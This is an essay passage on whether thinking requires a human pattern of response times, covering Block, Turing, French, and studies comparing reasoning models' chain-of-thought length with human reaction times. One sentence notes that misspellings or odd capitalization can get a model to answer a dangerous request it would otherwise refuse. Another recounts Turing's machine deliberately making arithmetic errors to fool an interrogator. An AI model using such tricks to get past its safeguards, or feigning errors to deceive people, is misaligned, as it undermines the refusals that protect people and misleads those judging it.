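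This is mimicry in a wider sense, of abilities rather than response times. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable if the first is true. When it seemed that networks could not combine ideas systematically, the fact that people can was strong evidence that the mind uses symbols. If networks can do it too, that fact is much weaker evidence for symbols, though it is not evidence against them.

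Griffiths and colleagues limit their claim to Marr's algorithmic level. At the top level, they describe the problems people solve in terms of symbolic systems such as logic and grammar, and they note that the successful networks learned from data generated by such systems. A defender of symbols could add that a network may have learned to carry out symbolic operations, in which case its success would not count against a symbolic algorithm. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this and expect the truth to lie somewhere between networks purely implementing symbolic systems and networks using no symbols at all.

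They also acknowledge that language models differ greatly from people. The models learn from trillions of words, whereas a person learns from an estimated 10 million to 100 million, and models trained on that few are much less capable. Misspellings or unusual capitalization can lead a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse.

The case for networks as models of human algorithms rests partly on human errors. Both people and language models let their knowledge of the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is logically valid. A purely symbolic system gives no reason to expect this error, so the error is better evidence for a network-like process than correct judgments are. It is not decisive, though, because a person could apply logical rules correctly on some occasions and on others guess from whether the conclusion sounds true.

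## Whether thinking requires a human complexity profile

A machine might turn out to solve problems by an algorithm that no person uses. Psychologists would then reject it as a model of human thought, but it would not follow that the machine doesn't think. Pylyshyn proposed strong equivalence as a standard for explaining how people think, so anyone who wants to make it a condition for thinking in general needs a further argument. A strong version of that argument runs as follows:

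1. Thinking is a kind of process, so a system can give the right answers without thinking.
2. Two processes are of the same kind only if they carry out the same algorithm.
3. Human thinking is the one settled case, so a system thinks only if its process is of the same kind as the human one.
4. Two systems that carry out the same algorithm have the same complexity profile.
5. Therefore, a system whose complexity profile differs from the human one does not think.

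The conclusion follows. If the system were thinking, its process would be of the human kind, so it would carry out the human algorithm and have the human complexity profile. But a system could have that profile without thinking, so having the profile doesn't show that a system thinks.

### Stored conversations and borrowed intelligence

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) defends the premise that thinking is a kind of process. Block calls his view psychologism. It holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. His opponent holds that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. Block says "capacity" rather than "disposition" to make the opposing view as strong as he can, because someone who is paralysed or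 pretends to be stupid isn't disposed to reply sensibly but still has the capacity.

The machine with the stored conversations has this capacity too, for a test of any length, as long as its programmers know the length in advance. Yet if it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. His moves are excellent on both boards, but once we know his method, we no longer take them as evidence that he is good at chess.

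The machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. It doesn't matter much that its replies came from intelligent people. Block adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block works with an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's test takes 100 sentences, the machine needs

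(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his opponent is making a claim about what intelligence is, so a merely possible counterexample is enough. This is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible conversation. It is less effective against someone who treats sensible conversation as very strong evidence of thought, because nothing we are likely to meet could produce it from a complete list.

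Another objection starts from the common practice of speeding up software by calculating results in advance and storing them. Suppose programmers begin with a complete computer model of someone's mind and keep doing this until only stored replies are left. Each change preserves what the program would say, and it is hard to say which one removed the thinking. If the original program thinks, perhaps the list of replies does too. But small changes can add up to a real difference, as when someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain. It also seems natural to say that the thinking happened when the programmers ran the model to obtain the replies.

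*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. Block had considered one way in which its behaviour might differ from a person's. If the programmers finished their work last year, the machine has no prepared opinions about this year's events. He answers that they could imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years. The machine could even respond sensibly to news the judge tells it, since the list covers everything the judge might type. The judge would therefore struggle to find a fault in its behaviour within the hour, and Block's explanation, that the machine lacks intelligence because of its internal processing, seems better.

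There is good reason to think that processing matters to whether a system thinks. But Block has ruled out only one kind of processing, which doesn't show that thinking requires a human complexity profile, since that requirement would rule out every kind but one.

### Intelligent Martians

Block himself rejects that further step. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and whose behaviour we can't tell apart from our own. Psychologists from both planets then discover that Martian minds work differently from ours, as if two teams of engineers had made different design choices throughout. For example, one team might build a reasoner that applies its rules of inference directly to English sentences, while the other might build one that first translates the sentences into a logical notation, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules. Block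 thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent.

He doesn't discuss how long the two reasoners would take, but they could easily have different complexity profiles. Suppose the first needs six units of time for each inference, while the second needs one unit to translate each word and two for each inference.

| Problem | Reasoning directly in English | Translating first |
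|---|---|---|
| 60 words, 2 inferences | 12 units | 64 units |
| 15 words, 8 inferences | 48 units | 31 units |

The first reasoner takes four times as long on the short problem as on the long one, while the second solves the short problem in about half the time it needs for the long one. Both work out what follows from the sentences they receive. If people reason in English, the second is a poor model of them, but its solution times are no evidence that it isn't reasoning.

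The premise that processes are of the same kind only if they carry out the same algorithm is therefore too strict. Every process belongs to many kinds at once. Someone who works out 34 × 12 in columns is doing column multiplication, but she is also multiplying and doing arithmetic. Someone who adds 34 twelve times is also multiplying and doing arithmetic, though by a different method. Pylyshyn classified processes by algorithm because he wanted to explain how people get their answers. A defender of the requirement has to show that "thinking" is as specific as "column multiplication" and not more like "multiplying". Block's machine shows that the word is more specific than "giving sensible replies", but there are many classifications between that and a single algorithm.

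In 1950, Turing asked whether machines might do something that ought to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He considered this a very strong objection to the imitation game, since a machine could fail the game by thinking in its own way. He replied that we need not worry about the objection if some machine can play the game well. Success in the game is therefore at most a sufficient condition for thinking, and failure is only weak evidence that a machine doesn't think.

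In the sample exchange in Turing's imitation game, the respondent pauses for thirty seconds and then gives a wrong sum. A computer that added at its usual speed or never made a mistake would reveal that it was a machine. Turing says a machine built for the game would therefore deliberately make arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator. A machine in the game can thus imitate a human pattern of speed and error while calculating by a different method.

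If thinking required only a human pattern of response times, any fast machine could meet the requirement by delaying its answers. If the times must instead come from the work of solving the problem, the requirement is about the algorithm, and response times are only evidence of which algorithm the system uses.

### Seagulls and the settled case

The philosophy of language gives some support to the premise that thinking must be of the human kind. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam argued that a word such as "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as familiar samples of gold. Iron pyrites looks like gold but isn't gold, even if people once called it that. Our familiar samples of thinking are human, so if "thinking" works the same way, a system with a different underlying process would only appear to think.

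Block himself uses Putnam's idea to answer the charge that he is giving "intelligent" a new meaning. In a note, he suggests that if human information processing belongs to a single natural kind, the word applies to that kind. A natural kind is a group whose members share an underlying nature, as samples of gold do. Samples alone don't determine how broad the kind is, since a gold ring is a sample of both gold and metal. Human processing may likewise belong to a broad kind that includes the Martians' processing, in which case the Martians think.

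Block doubts that any single kind of processing lies behind all intelligent behaviour. He says that his machine lacks "richness", which may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving, and he regrets that he can't say more. He can reject a machine that merely searches a list and accept Martians who are as versatile as we are, but without a fuller account he has no rule for the cases in between.

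French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, uses a parable to show the problem with taking one settled case as the standard. On a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals, two philosophers try to define flight. They can't agree, so they certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Bullets and soap bubbles fail the test, as they should, but so do helicopters, bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers acknowledge that a machine that fails might still fly. The argument that thinking requires a human complexity profile omits this caution, so it makes a mistake like concluding that helicopters don't fly because they fail the seagull test.

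French thinks the imitation game is a seagull test, partly because an interrogator could identify the human from very small differences in response time. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The day before the game, the interrogator measures a group of people's average recognition times for a set of words and non-words. She then gives the same task to the two hidden players and picks as the human the one whose times are closer to the averages, so she is comparing complexity profiles on a scale of milliseconds.

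French calls such questions subcognitive, because they reveal unconscious associations between concepts. He argues that the interrogator could get at the same associations without timing the answers. She could ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. The first sounds awful and the second rather sweet, though neither is a word. She could also use ordinary words, and ask for a rating of dry leaves as hiding places on a scale from 0 to 10. A definition of dry leaves doesn't mention hiding, but someone who played in them as a child will make the connection.

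Even the shape of a body can affect the answers. French imagines someone exactly like us but with eyes on his knees. Crawling, cycling and wearing long trousers would be very different experiences for him, so he would form different associations. A patient interrogator could therefore tell him apart from other people, though nobody would say that the position of his eyes determines whether he can think. French repeated the claim about physical differences in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000).

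French also predicted that a computer without human experience would invariably fail. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, argued that a computer without a body could answer such questions using statistics from a very large collection of text. When French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, compared his program's ratings with people's, they found little resemblance. People thought lawyers were most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. The program rated them most like children, followed by computers, cats and telephones.

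That program used little more than how often words occur together, so its failure is a poor guide to what a modern language model can learn from text. But French's point about intelligence doesn't depend on his prediction. A computer that learned all the human associations would pass the test, and another intelligent system with different ones would still fail.

French holds that any intelligent system needs some network of associated, overlapping concepts below the level of its explicit reasoning, because otherwise someone would have to define every category for every context in advance. Shoes are not food, for example, but they may become food for a person who hasn't eaten in ten days. He sees no reason why this network should be the same as ours.

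### People with different profiles

The requirement has consequences for people that its defenders would hardly accept. In Japan, China, India and elsewhere, some children learn arithmetic on an abacus and later calculate by imagining one. Each column of a Japanese abacus has four lower beads worth 1 each and one upper bead worth 5. To add 4 to 5, a user pushes the four lower beads up together. When she adds 1 to 4, all the lower beads are already in use, so she brings in the upper bead and takes the four lower ones away. The table compares this method with that of a child who counts on from the larger number.

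| Problem | Counting on from the larger number | Movements on the abacus |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 1 | 1 count | 2 movements |
| 2 + 2 | 2 counts | 1 movement |
| 4 + 3 | 3 counts | 2 movements |
| 5 + 4 | 4 counts | 1 movement |

The two complexity profiles have a correlation of about −0.45 over these four problems. People experienced in calculation may remember such small sums instead of working them out, but the same movements recur in longer calculations.

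In 1984 the psychologist James Stigler found evidence that children who use a mental abacus go through the same steps as they would on a physical one. They took longer over calculations that would need more steps on a physical abacus. Some of their wrong answers were off by 5 in one column, as they would be if an upper bead were misplaced. They could also tell whether a pictured arrangement of beads would occur partway through a calculation. In 2012 Michael Frank and David Barner reported that speaking while calculating interfered relatively little with practised abacus users, unlike people without the training.

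People can also differ without any special training. The physicist Richard Feynman found that he could read but not talk while counting seconds in his head. His friend John Tukey, a statistician, could talk but not read. Feynman was saying the numbers to himself, whereas Tukey was watching an imaginary tape with numbers on it. In 2010 Adam Zeman and his colleagues described a man who had lost the ability to form mental images. He could still judge correctly whether two rotated shapes were the same, but his response times didn't rise steadily with the angle between them, as most people's do.

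All these people were plainly thinking, though Feynman and Tukey had different profiles when they counted. So a different profile doesn't mean that a system does not think.

A defender could relax the requirement so that a system needs to match the complexity profile of only one person, whoever that is. But then whether a machine thinks would depend on which methods people had invented. A machine that calculated with imaginary beads would not have been thinking before anyone invented the abacus, and would have started thinking afterwards without changing. The first person to use the method would not have counted as thinking either, unless we counted her simply because she is human.

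More plausibly, abacus users and other people share a functional architecture and have only learned different algorithms for it. Pylyshyn could say this, since he distinguished the architecture from the programs that run on it. But it means giving up the premise that processes of the same kind carry out the same algorithm. Systems of the same kind could then have different complexity profiles, so a mismatch in arithmetic would not show that a machine lacks the human architecture. Researchers would have to compare performance on many tasks, and probably also how it changes with practice.

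An experimenter can account for variation among people by asking whether a machine differs from the average person more than people differ from one another. This is sensible for describing typical human performance, but as a test of whether something thinks, it counts against anyone unusual. In French's timing game, a machine that imitated human averages could beat a person who had learned her associations in an unusual way.

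The premise that systems using the same algorithm have the same complexity profile is true of step counts but not of measured times, which also depend on how long each basic operation takes. So even someone who accepted the rest of the argument could not conclude from an unfamiliar pattern of response times alone that a system doesn't think.

### Growth instead of a matching profile

A weaker requirement would consider only how fast the number of steps a system needs grows with the size of the problem. Computer scientists distinguish polynomial growth, in which the number of steps rises no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, from exponential growth, in which each addition to the size multiplies the number of steps. In 2011 the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that this distinction should interest philosophers. The difference between n steps and 2n steps may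 depend only on the machine's design, whereas the difference between polynomial and exponential growth stays the same across most designs.

Aaronson supposes, generously, that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits of information before one decides that the other is conscious. There are finitely many such exchanges, so a list of stored conversations could in principle contain a suitable response to each. No proof about what computers can compute could therefore show that a machine must fail the imitation game. But such a list is odd because its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. With a vocabulary of 850 words, there are about 2 × 10²⁹ strings of ten words and about 4 × 10⁵⁸ strings of twenty. A method whose number of steps grew as the square of the length would need only four times as many steps for the longer strings.

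In 2009 the computer scientist Hector Levesque made a similar point with arithmetic. A book that listed the sum of every set of twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, but column addition needs only about 190 additions of single digits, apart from the carries. If someone gets all these sums right using a book of ordinary size, the book must contain something like a method of addition. By the same reasoning, a compact program that could converse about anything would presumably need general concepts and ways of reasoning. Aaronson found this argument interesting but was reluctant to conclude that polynomial growth distinguishes having a mind from lacking one.

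This requirement has advantages over requiring a profile that matches people's. It excludes the giant list without excluding Martians or abacus users, and it doesn't treat people as the standard.

Block had already discussed a proposal of this kind, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett put to him in 1978. Dennett proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly while averting an exponential explosion of search. Block notes that anyone who adopts this definition accepts his main point, since it places a condition on internal processing. He then asks what "averting" means. If a system only has to postpone the explosion until the conversation ends, a cleverly compressed list might qualify as intelligent in a short enough test. If the system has to avoid exponential growth altogether, people might not qualify, because our methods may work only on problems that are small enough.

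This is a serious difficulty, though a defender could say that the growth rate matters only for a system's main methods, not for every problem it works on. Someone who solves a puzzle by trying all the combinations is still thinking. A further problem is that a growth rate describes what happens as problems get larger without limit, while people have finite lives and memories. Aaronson acknowledges that it is unclear whether the imitation game makes sense for arbitrarily long conversations.

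Block also describes machines that avoid the explosion but he still considers unintelligent. One calculates the movements of all the particles in your body and uses the result to control a robot that behaves as you would. Simulating a year instead of an hour requires no new apparatus, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the time simulated. Others simulate your neurons or your psychological mechanisms. Block thinks such a machine works out what your thinking would produce without doing any thinking itself, although he admits he has given only part of an argument.

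These cases are less convincing than the stored conversations, because a detailed simulation of everything in someone's mind may well have a mind. They are also a problem for anyone who relies on complexity profiles. If the computer needs 1,000 seconds to simulate each second of your life, a problem that takes you 1.2 seconds will take it 1,200, and one that takes you 2.4 seconds will take it 2,400. Its profile matches yours perfectly, even though its basic operations calculate the motions of particles.

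### A coarser description of the process

Another way to weaken the requirement is to compare processes in less detail. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) agree with Block that output isn't enough, and hold that intelligence consists in attempting, failing and revising. They think Pylyshyn's standard is too demanding for comparisons between brains and computers. They rename it "hard equivalence" and use "strong equivalence" for a looser standard of their own, which we will call a process match to avoid confusion. Two systems match to the extent that they share seven features, even if they realise those features differently.

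Richardson and colleagues also judged which of these features nine kinds of AI system have. The systems range from early prompting methods to coding agents and programs that automate research. For each feature, they asked whether a system really carries it out, only appears to in its output, or does neither.

| Feature | Example in people | Judgment on the nine kinds of AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and revision | A mathematician's abandoned approaches | All carry it out, but reasoning models only on hard enough tasks |
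| Extension over time | Years of work on one problem | All only appear to |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Recognising that a problem is badly posed | All only appear to |
| Feedback from the material | A painter responding to the canvas | Seven carry it out |
| Framing by values | Judging which problems are worth solving | One appears to |
| Accountability to others | Peer review | Four appear to |
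| Formation | Becoming a scientist who can do such work | Three appear to |

The paper proposes testing people and machines with the same tasks, called process audits. One gives the solver a problem that lacks the information needed for a single answer, to see whether it notices. Others introduce new information partway through, or challenge an answer to see whether the solver deals with the objection or just gives in. In the last, the solver returns to a problem in a later session without its stored record of the first session. A solver could score higher than another on these audits while giving a worse answer. The paper is theoretical and reports no audit results.

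Richardson and colleagues call hard equivalence "neither attainable nor desirable" for AI. They consider it unattainable because a language model is unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about two algorithms that nobody yet fully knows. They consider it undesirable because different ways of realising cognition are valuable. That is a good reason to build machines that differ from us, but it doesn't give a psychologist who wants to explain human arithmetic a reason to accept a model with the wrong algorithm.

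The seven features are also a doubtful guide to what counts as thinking. Someone who works out 34 × 12 in her head in a few seconds is thinking, but she may make no failed attempts and be accountable to nobody. On the other hand, Richardson and colleagues find the same cycle of trial, resistance and revision in honeybee swarms choosing a nest site and in slime moulds, which are single cells without a nervous system. They accept this because they want to describe intelligence in a way that isn't limited to people, but many people would say that a slime mould solves a problem without thinking.

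Some of the judgments depend on debatable rules. Under one rule, an AI system extends its work over time only if the system itself carries forward what it did earlier, and reading its own notes does not count. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, so he would have needed notes to continue a piece of work the next day. He could still hold a conversation and do crosswords, so Richardson and colleagues could not treat this feature as necessary for thinking. They could say instead that he matched other people on fewer features, since a process match is a matter of degree.

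None of the seven features concerns relative difficulty. A system could do well on every audit and still take longer to do 2 + 2 than a page of algebra, so the proposal is an alternative to a matching complexity profile, not a weaker form of it.

### A requirement for human-like thinking

The requirement for a human complexity profile is most defensible when it applies only to thinking as people do. French comes close to this view when he says that the imitation game really tests whether machines can think exactly like human beings, which he finds much less interesting than whether they can think. If a machine adds by the method people use, with basic operations of similar relative durations, the sums that take people longer should also take it longer, so a machine without this pattern isn't adding as people do.

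Requiring human-like thinking to have a human complexity profile specifies which likeness matters, so it says more than that human-like thinking has to be like human thinking. A machine can be a million times faster than a person and still have the same complexity profile, while one that chats in a warm and hesitant way may have a completely different profile. The requirement also has practical uses. A teacher who wants a program to predict which exercises her pupils will find difficult needs it to share their difficulties, or at least to represent them accurately, though an accountant who only wants correct totals doesn't need a program like that.

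Because people differ, requiring a human complexity profile makes sense only for a particular task and group of people. A program's profile might match that of children who count on their fingers but not that of children who imagine an abacus, and neither result would make the program more human-like overall. French's man with eyes on his knees might differ from us in his associations and still do long division exactly as we do.

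A mismatch can still be indirect evidence about whether a system thinks, if it points to a method that we have independent reason to reject. A machine that takes the same time over every question, however hard, may be looking up stored answers. Its constant timing is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the machine uses lookup. A language model that answers in a single forward pass also does roughly the same amount of computation for every question, and it has no list of complete conversations to search.

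## Reasoning models that take longer where people take longer

Since 2025, researchers have compared the complexity profiles of reasoning models with those of people. They use the length of a model's chain of thought as a rough measure of its work on a problem, and reaction time for people.

### Seven tasks

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave the same problems to people and to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They recorded how long people took to respond and how many tokens R1 wrote before answering. They counted tokens instead of timing the model because its processing time depends more on the computer than on the effort a problem takes (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). In the equation T = a + bc, the token count stands in for c, the number of steps. People's times also include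 a, which covers reading the problem and pressing a key.

There were seven tasks. Hu and Wang (2026) later adapted six of them in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, and the table gives the numbers of problems and people for the adapted versions.

| Task | What the solver has to do | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | Calculate an exact answer | 84 | 60 for both formats |
| Arithmetic in words | Calculate an exact answer | 84 | 60 for both formats |
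| Syllogisms | Solve problems in deductive logic | 32 | 24 |
| Logic-ALE | Judge whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | Combine comparisons, such as A is taller than B and B is taller than C | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive reasoning | Make a judgment about causes in a short story | 144 | 58 |
| ARC | Work out how one coloured grid turns into another, and apply the same change to a new one | not used | not used |

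Hu and Wang report that, in the original study's main results, R1's token counts and people's reaction times had an average correlation of 0.57 within a task and a correlation of 0.97 across the seven task averages. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and R1, and the ARC puzzles took the most.

The match was much closer in some tasks than in others. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gives the original correlations as 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning. If 0.57 is a simple average over the seven tasks, the other five averaged about 0.66. De Varda and colleagues also replicated their findings with five other reasoning models that anyone can download, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B.

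Nobody had adjusted these models to fit the reaction times. Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research, told MIT News that people who build such models "don't care if they do it like humans". Reinforcement learning rewarded R1 for correct answers, regardless of what people find difficult. This makes the match more impressive than one from a psychological model whose parameters were chosen to fit the data. But R1 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including many worked solutions, so its chains of thought are not independent of how people reason on paper.

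The study also presented the results as a challenge to the view that human-like thinking requires a symbolic architecture. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that researchers still disagree about whether reasoning models themselves carry out symbolic processes. The objection seems right, and it would apply even if the match between models and people were perfect.

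### Averages over tasks and problems within a task

The correlation of 0.97 supports a different claim from the one of 0.57, although it looks much more impressive. It shows that R1 writes more on the kinds of problem that take people longer. The correlation of 0.57 is within a task, and measures whether R1 writes more on the particular problems that people find harder, such as the harder sums in a set of sums. Either correlation can be high when the other is low, as the following invented numbers show.

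| Problem | Person | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sum | 3 seconds | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Hard sum | 5 seconds | 200 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| Easy syllogism | 15 seconds | 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Hard syllogism | 25 seconds | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Easy grid puzzle | 50 seconds | 3,000 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Hard grid puzzle | 70 seconds | 3,000 tokens | 300 tokens |

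Program A writes the same number of tokens for every problem within a task. Its task averages correlate perfectly with the person's, even though it writes no more for a hard sum than for an easy one. Program B always writes more for the harder problem of a pair, but its task averages correlate at −0.96 with the person's.

Unlike program A's, R1's token counts also varied with difficulty within tasks. The lower correlation is therefore more informative about algorithms. Sternberg could infer a search process from reaction times because his trials differed only in the number of digits and whether the test digit was among them. But sums and grid puzzles differ in so many ways that almost any system able to solve both would need more steps for the puzzles.

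The cross-task correlation also rests on only seven points. By the usual formula, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.97 is then about 0.80 to 0.996, and even this assumes that the tasks are a random sample of reasoning tasks, which they are not. ARC may have extreme values here, and one such task can have a large effect on the correlation. When Hu and Wang left ARC out and averaged over the two GPT-OSS models, they found a correlation of about 0.89 across six tasks, so the result does not depend on ARC alone.

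The gap between the correlations of 0.97 across tasks and 0.57 within them doesn't show that the match within tasks is poor. Averaging over a whole task removes most of the accidental variation in single problems, just as averaging over trials made Sternberg's line so straight. Problems within a task also differ less in difficulty, so the same amount of accidental variation lowers the correlation more. Still, a correlation of 0.57 means that a straight line through the token counts accounts for only about a third of the variance in people's times.

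### When form gives no clue to difficulty

Some problems look hard before anyone has tried to solve them. Consider two valid arguments, whose forms come from Arthur:

1. All poets are dreamers. All dreamers are optimists. Therefore all poets are optimists.
2. Some poets are not dreamers. All bakers are dreamers. Therefore some poets are not bakers.

The two arguments are about equally long, but people find the second harder. A model might have learned that arguments like the second usually need a long discussion, and it might write one without doing more work to reach the answer. This resembles Pylyshyn's explanation of map scanning, in which people take as long to respond as they know a movement would take.

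Arthur therefore used abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for evidence that doesn't settle the matter. Someone who sees wet grass may conclude that it rained, although a neighbour could have watered the lawn. In one of the problems, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. The solver must decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The correct answer is the phone, but the grammar doesn't indicate that answer or how hard it is to find.

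The problems came from an existing collection based on the beginnings and endings of short stories. People had written explanations of what happened in between, and others had changed them slightly to make them wrong. A language model had filtered out the pairs that were easiest to tell apart. Arthur kept only pairs of explanations that differed in length by at most one word, so that nobody could use length as a clue, and chose 160 problems at random. Each of 120 participants solved 40 of them online, and they chose the correct explanation 78.8 per cent of the time.

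Reading was a complication, because longer problems took people longer, with a correlation of 0.67 between length and reaction time. A model may also write more about a longer problem, if only because it repeats more of the text. Arthur removed the part of each measure that length could predict and correlated what was left. The result is called a partial correlation. If x is the token count, y the reaction time and z the length of the problem, it equals

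(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose token counts correlate at 0.50 with people's times and at 0.60 with text length. Given the correlation of 0.67 between times and length, the partial correlation between tokens and times, controlling for length, is only about 0.17. Text length would account for most of the apparent match.

Arthur's actual partial correlations were as follows.

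| Model | Partial correlation with human reaction time |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.20 |

All eight correlations are statistically significant. DeepSeek-V3 is the only non-reasoning model, so Arthur added "Let's think step by step" to its instructions to make it write out its reasoning. It had the lowest correlation, which Arthur takes as a sign that the chains of reasoning models capture something that ordinary text generation does not. But the gap between V3 and R1, its reasoning counterpart, was not significant (p = .217). The gap between V3 and GPT-OSS-120B is much larger, but these models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so it's hard to attribute the gap to reasoning training. The results are good evidence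 that written reasoning gets longer on problems that take people longer, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is responsible.

These figures come from a single run of each model, in which it always chose the most probable next token. Arthur also ran three models many times with some randomness and averaged the lengths of their chains. The correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B, and it rose slightly but not significantly for R1. This is probably because a single chain can be long by chance, when the model repeats itself or takes an unhelpful turn, and averaging reduces this variation, as it does with people's reaction times. The original study may therefore have underestimated the match within tasks.

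People's times contain random variation too, so no model could predict them perfectly. Arthur estimated this limit, called the noise ceiling, by repeatedly dividing the participants into two random groups and checking how well one group's average times predicted the other's. Correcting for the smaller size of the groups gave a reliability of 0.861. After the adjustment for length, GPT-OSS-120B accounted for 30.3 per cent of the variance in reaction times, which is about 35 per cent of what a perfect model could explain (0.303 / 0.861). The same calculation gives about 12 per cent for R1. So even the best model left about two thirds of the consistent differences between problems unexplained.

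Both measures were logarithms, which also makes the comparison more lenient than Pylyshyn's. Suppose three problems take a person 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and a model 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. The logarithms correlate perfectly, although the token count rises a hundredfold while the person's time quadruples. No fixed overhead and constant time per token would convert the token counts into the person's times, so the two systems would not be complexity-equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense.

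The models also made many of the same mistakes as people. Participants chose the correct explanation 82.5 per cent of the time on problems that R1 got right, but only 47.8 per cent on those it got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as evidence of reasoning, because he argues that models which had memorised the answers would have made few mistakes. But people did slightly worse than chance on the problems R1 got wrong. Some of the official answers may not have been the best explanations, in which case a good reasoner would often give the "wrong" answer.

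The choice of task deals well with the worry about logical form, but Arthur goes too far in saying that no shortcut is available. A model could have learned that certain topics, or stories with vague endings, usually call for a longer discussion. The stories are also public, and Arthur acknowledges that the models may have been trained on some of them.

### A bird and a car

Even if a model does more work on the problems that take people longer, it may do a different kind of work. In a 2026 letter to the journal that published the original study, Marin Dujmović argued that similar patterns of behaviour don't justify inferring a shared mechanism. According to Hu and Wang, he illustrated this by comparing a bird with a car.

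Suppose a bird flies at 40 kilometres an hour and a car drives at 80, and both make journeys of 10, 40 and 120 kilometres. The bird takes 15 minutes, one hour and three hours, and the car takes half as long each time. Their times correlate perfectly because both depend on the distance, even though wings and wheels have very little in common. Similarly, a grid puzzle may take both people and R1 longer than a sum because there is more to work out, whatever method the solver uses.

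Looking at smaller differences helps only if they affect the two mechanisms differently. A lake on the route forces the car to detour but not the bird, so comparing journeys of equal straight-line distance could reveal that one of them travels by road. A strong headwind slows both, so it wouldn't help tell them apart. The correlations within tasks are harder to explain by a task's general demands, but particular problems may still be demanding for almost any solver. For example, when two explanations in an abductive problem are almost equally plausible, a system may need longer to choose between them, whatever sensible method it uses.

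De Varda and colleagues replied that the match in effort between models and people is an empirical phenomenon worth explaining. According to Hu and Wang, they placed it at the rational level rather than the algorithmic one and acknowledged that more evidence is needed. That position leaves no basis for inferring a similar algorithm from a similar profile, or for claiming strong equivalence. On this reading, the statement in MIT News that the results show one way in which reasoning models are thinking like humans applies only to how much effort the models spend on which problems, and models and people may reach their answers in entirely different ways.

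### Thinking longer where it pays

An explanation at the rational level describes what a system with limited resources should do to achieve its goals. It belongs to Marr's top level and includes the limits on time and energy in the description of the problem. The relevant theory, rational metareasoning, treats each further bit of thinking as an action, which is worth taking as long as the expected improvement in the answer is worth more than the extra time.

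Suppose that a correct answer earns 100 points and each second spent on the problem loses 2 points. On an easy problem, a solver has a 90 per cent chance of being right after one second, 95 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three. Continuing for a second second adds 5 points on average, which is more than the 2 points lost, but a third adds only 1, so the solver should stop after two. On a harder problem, the chance after each successive second is 50, 60, 68, 74, 78, 81 and 82 per cent, so the solver should stop after six. If a problem is so hard that the chance stays at 10 per cent, the solver should answer after one second.

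The calculation doesn't depend on how the solver improves its chances. One solver might test possible answers in turn, while another works backwards from the goal. If their chances improve at the same rates and they face the same penalty for taking longer, both should spend two seconds on the easy problem and six on the harder one. A rational-level match would be a similarity of this kind. It requires more than weak equivalence, because it concerns how systems use their resources as well as what they answer, but it doesn't require them to share an algorithm.

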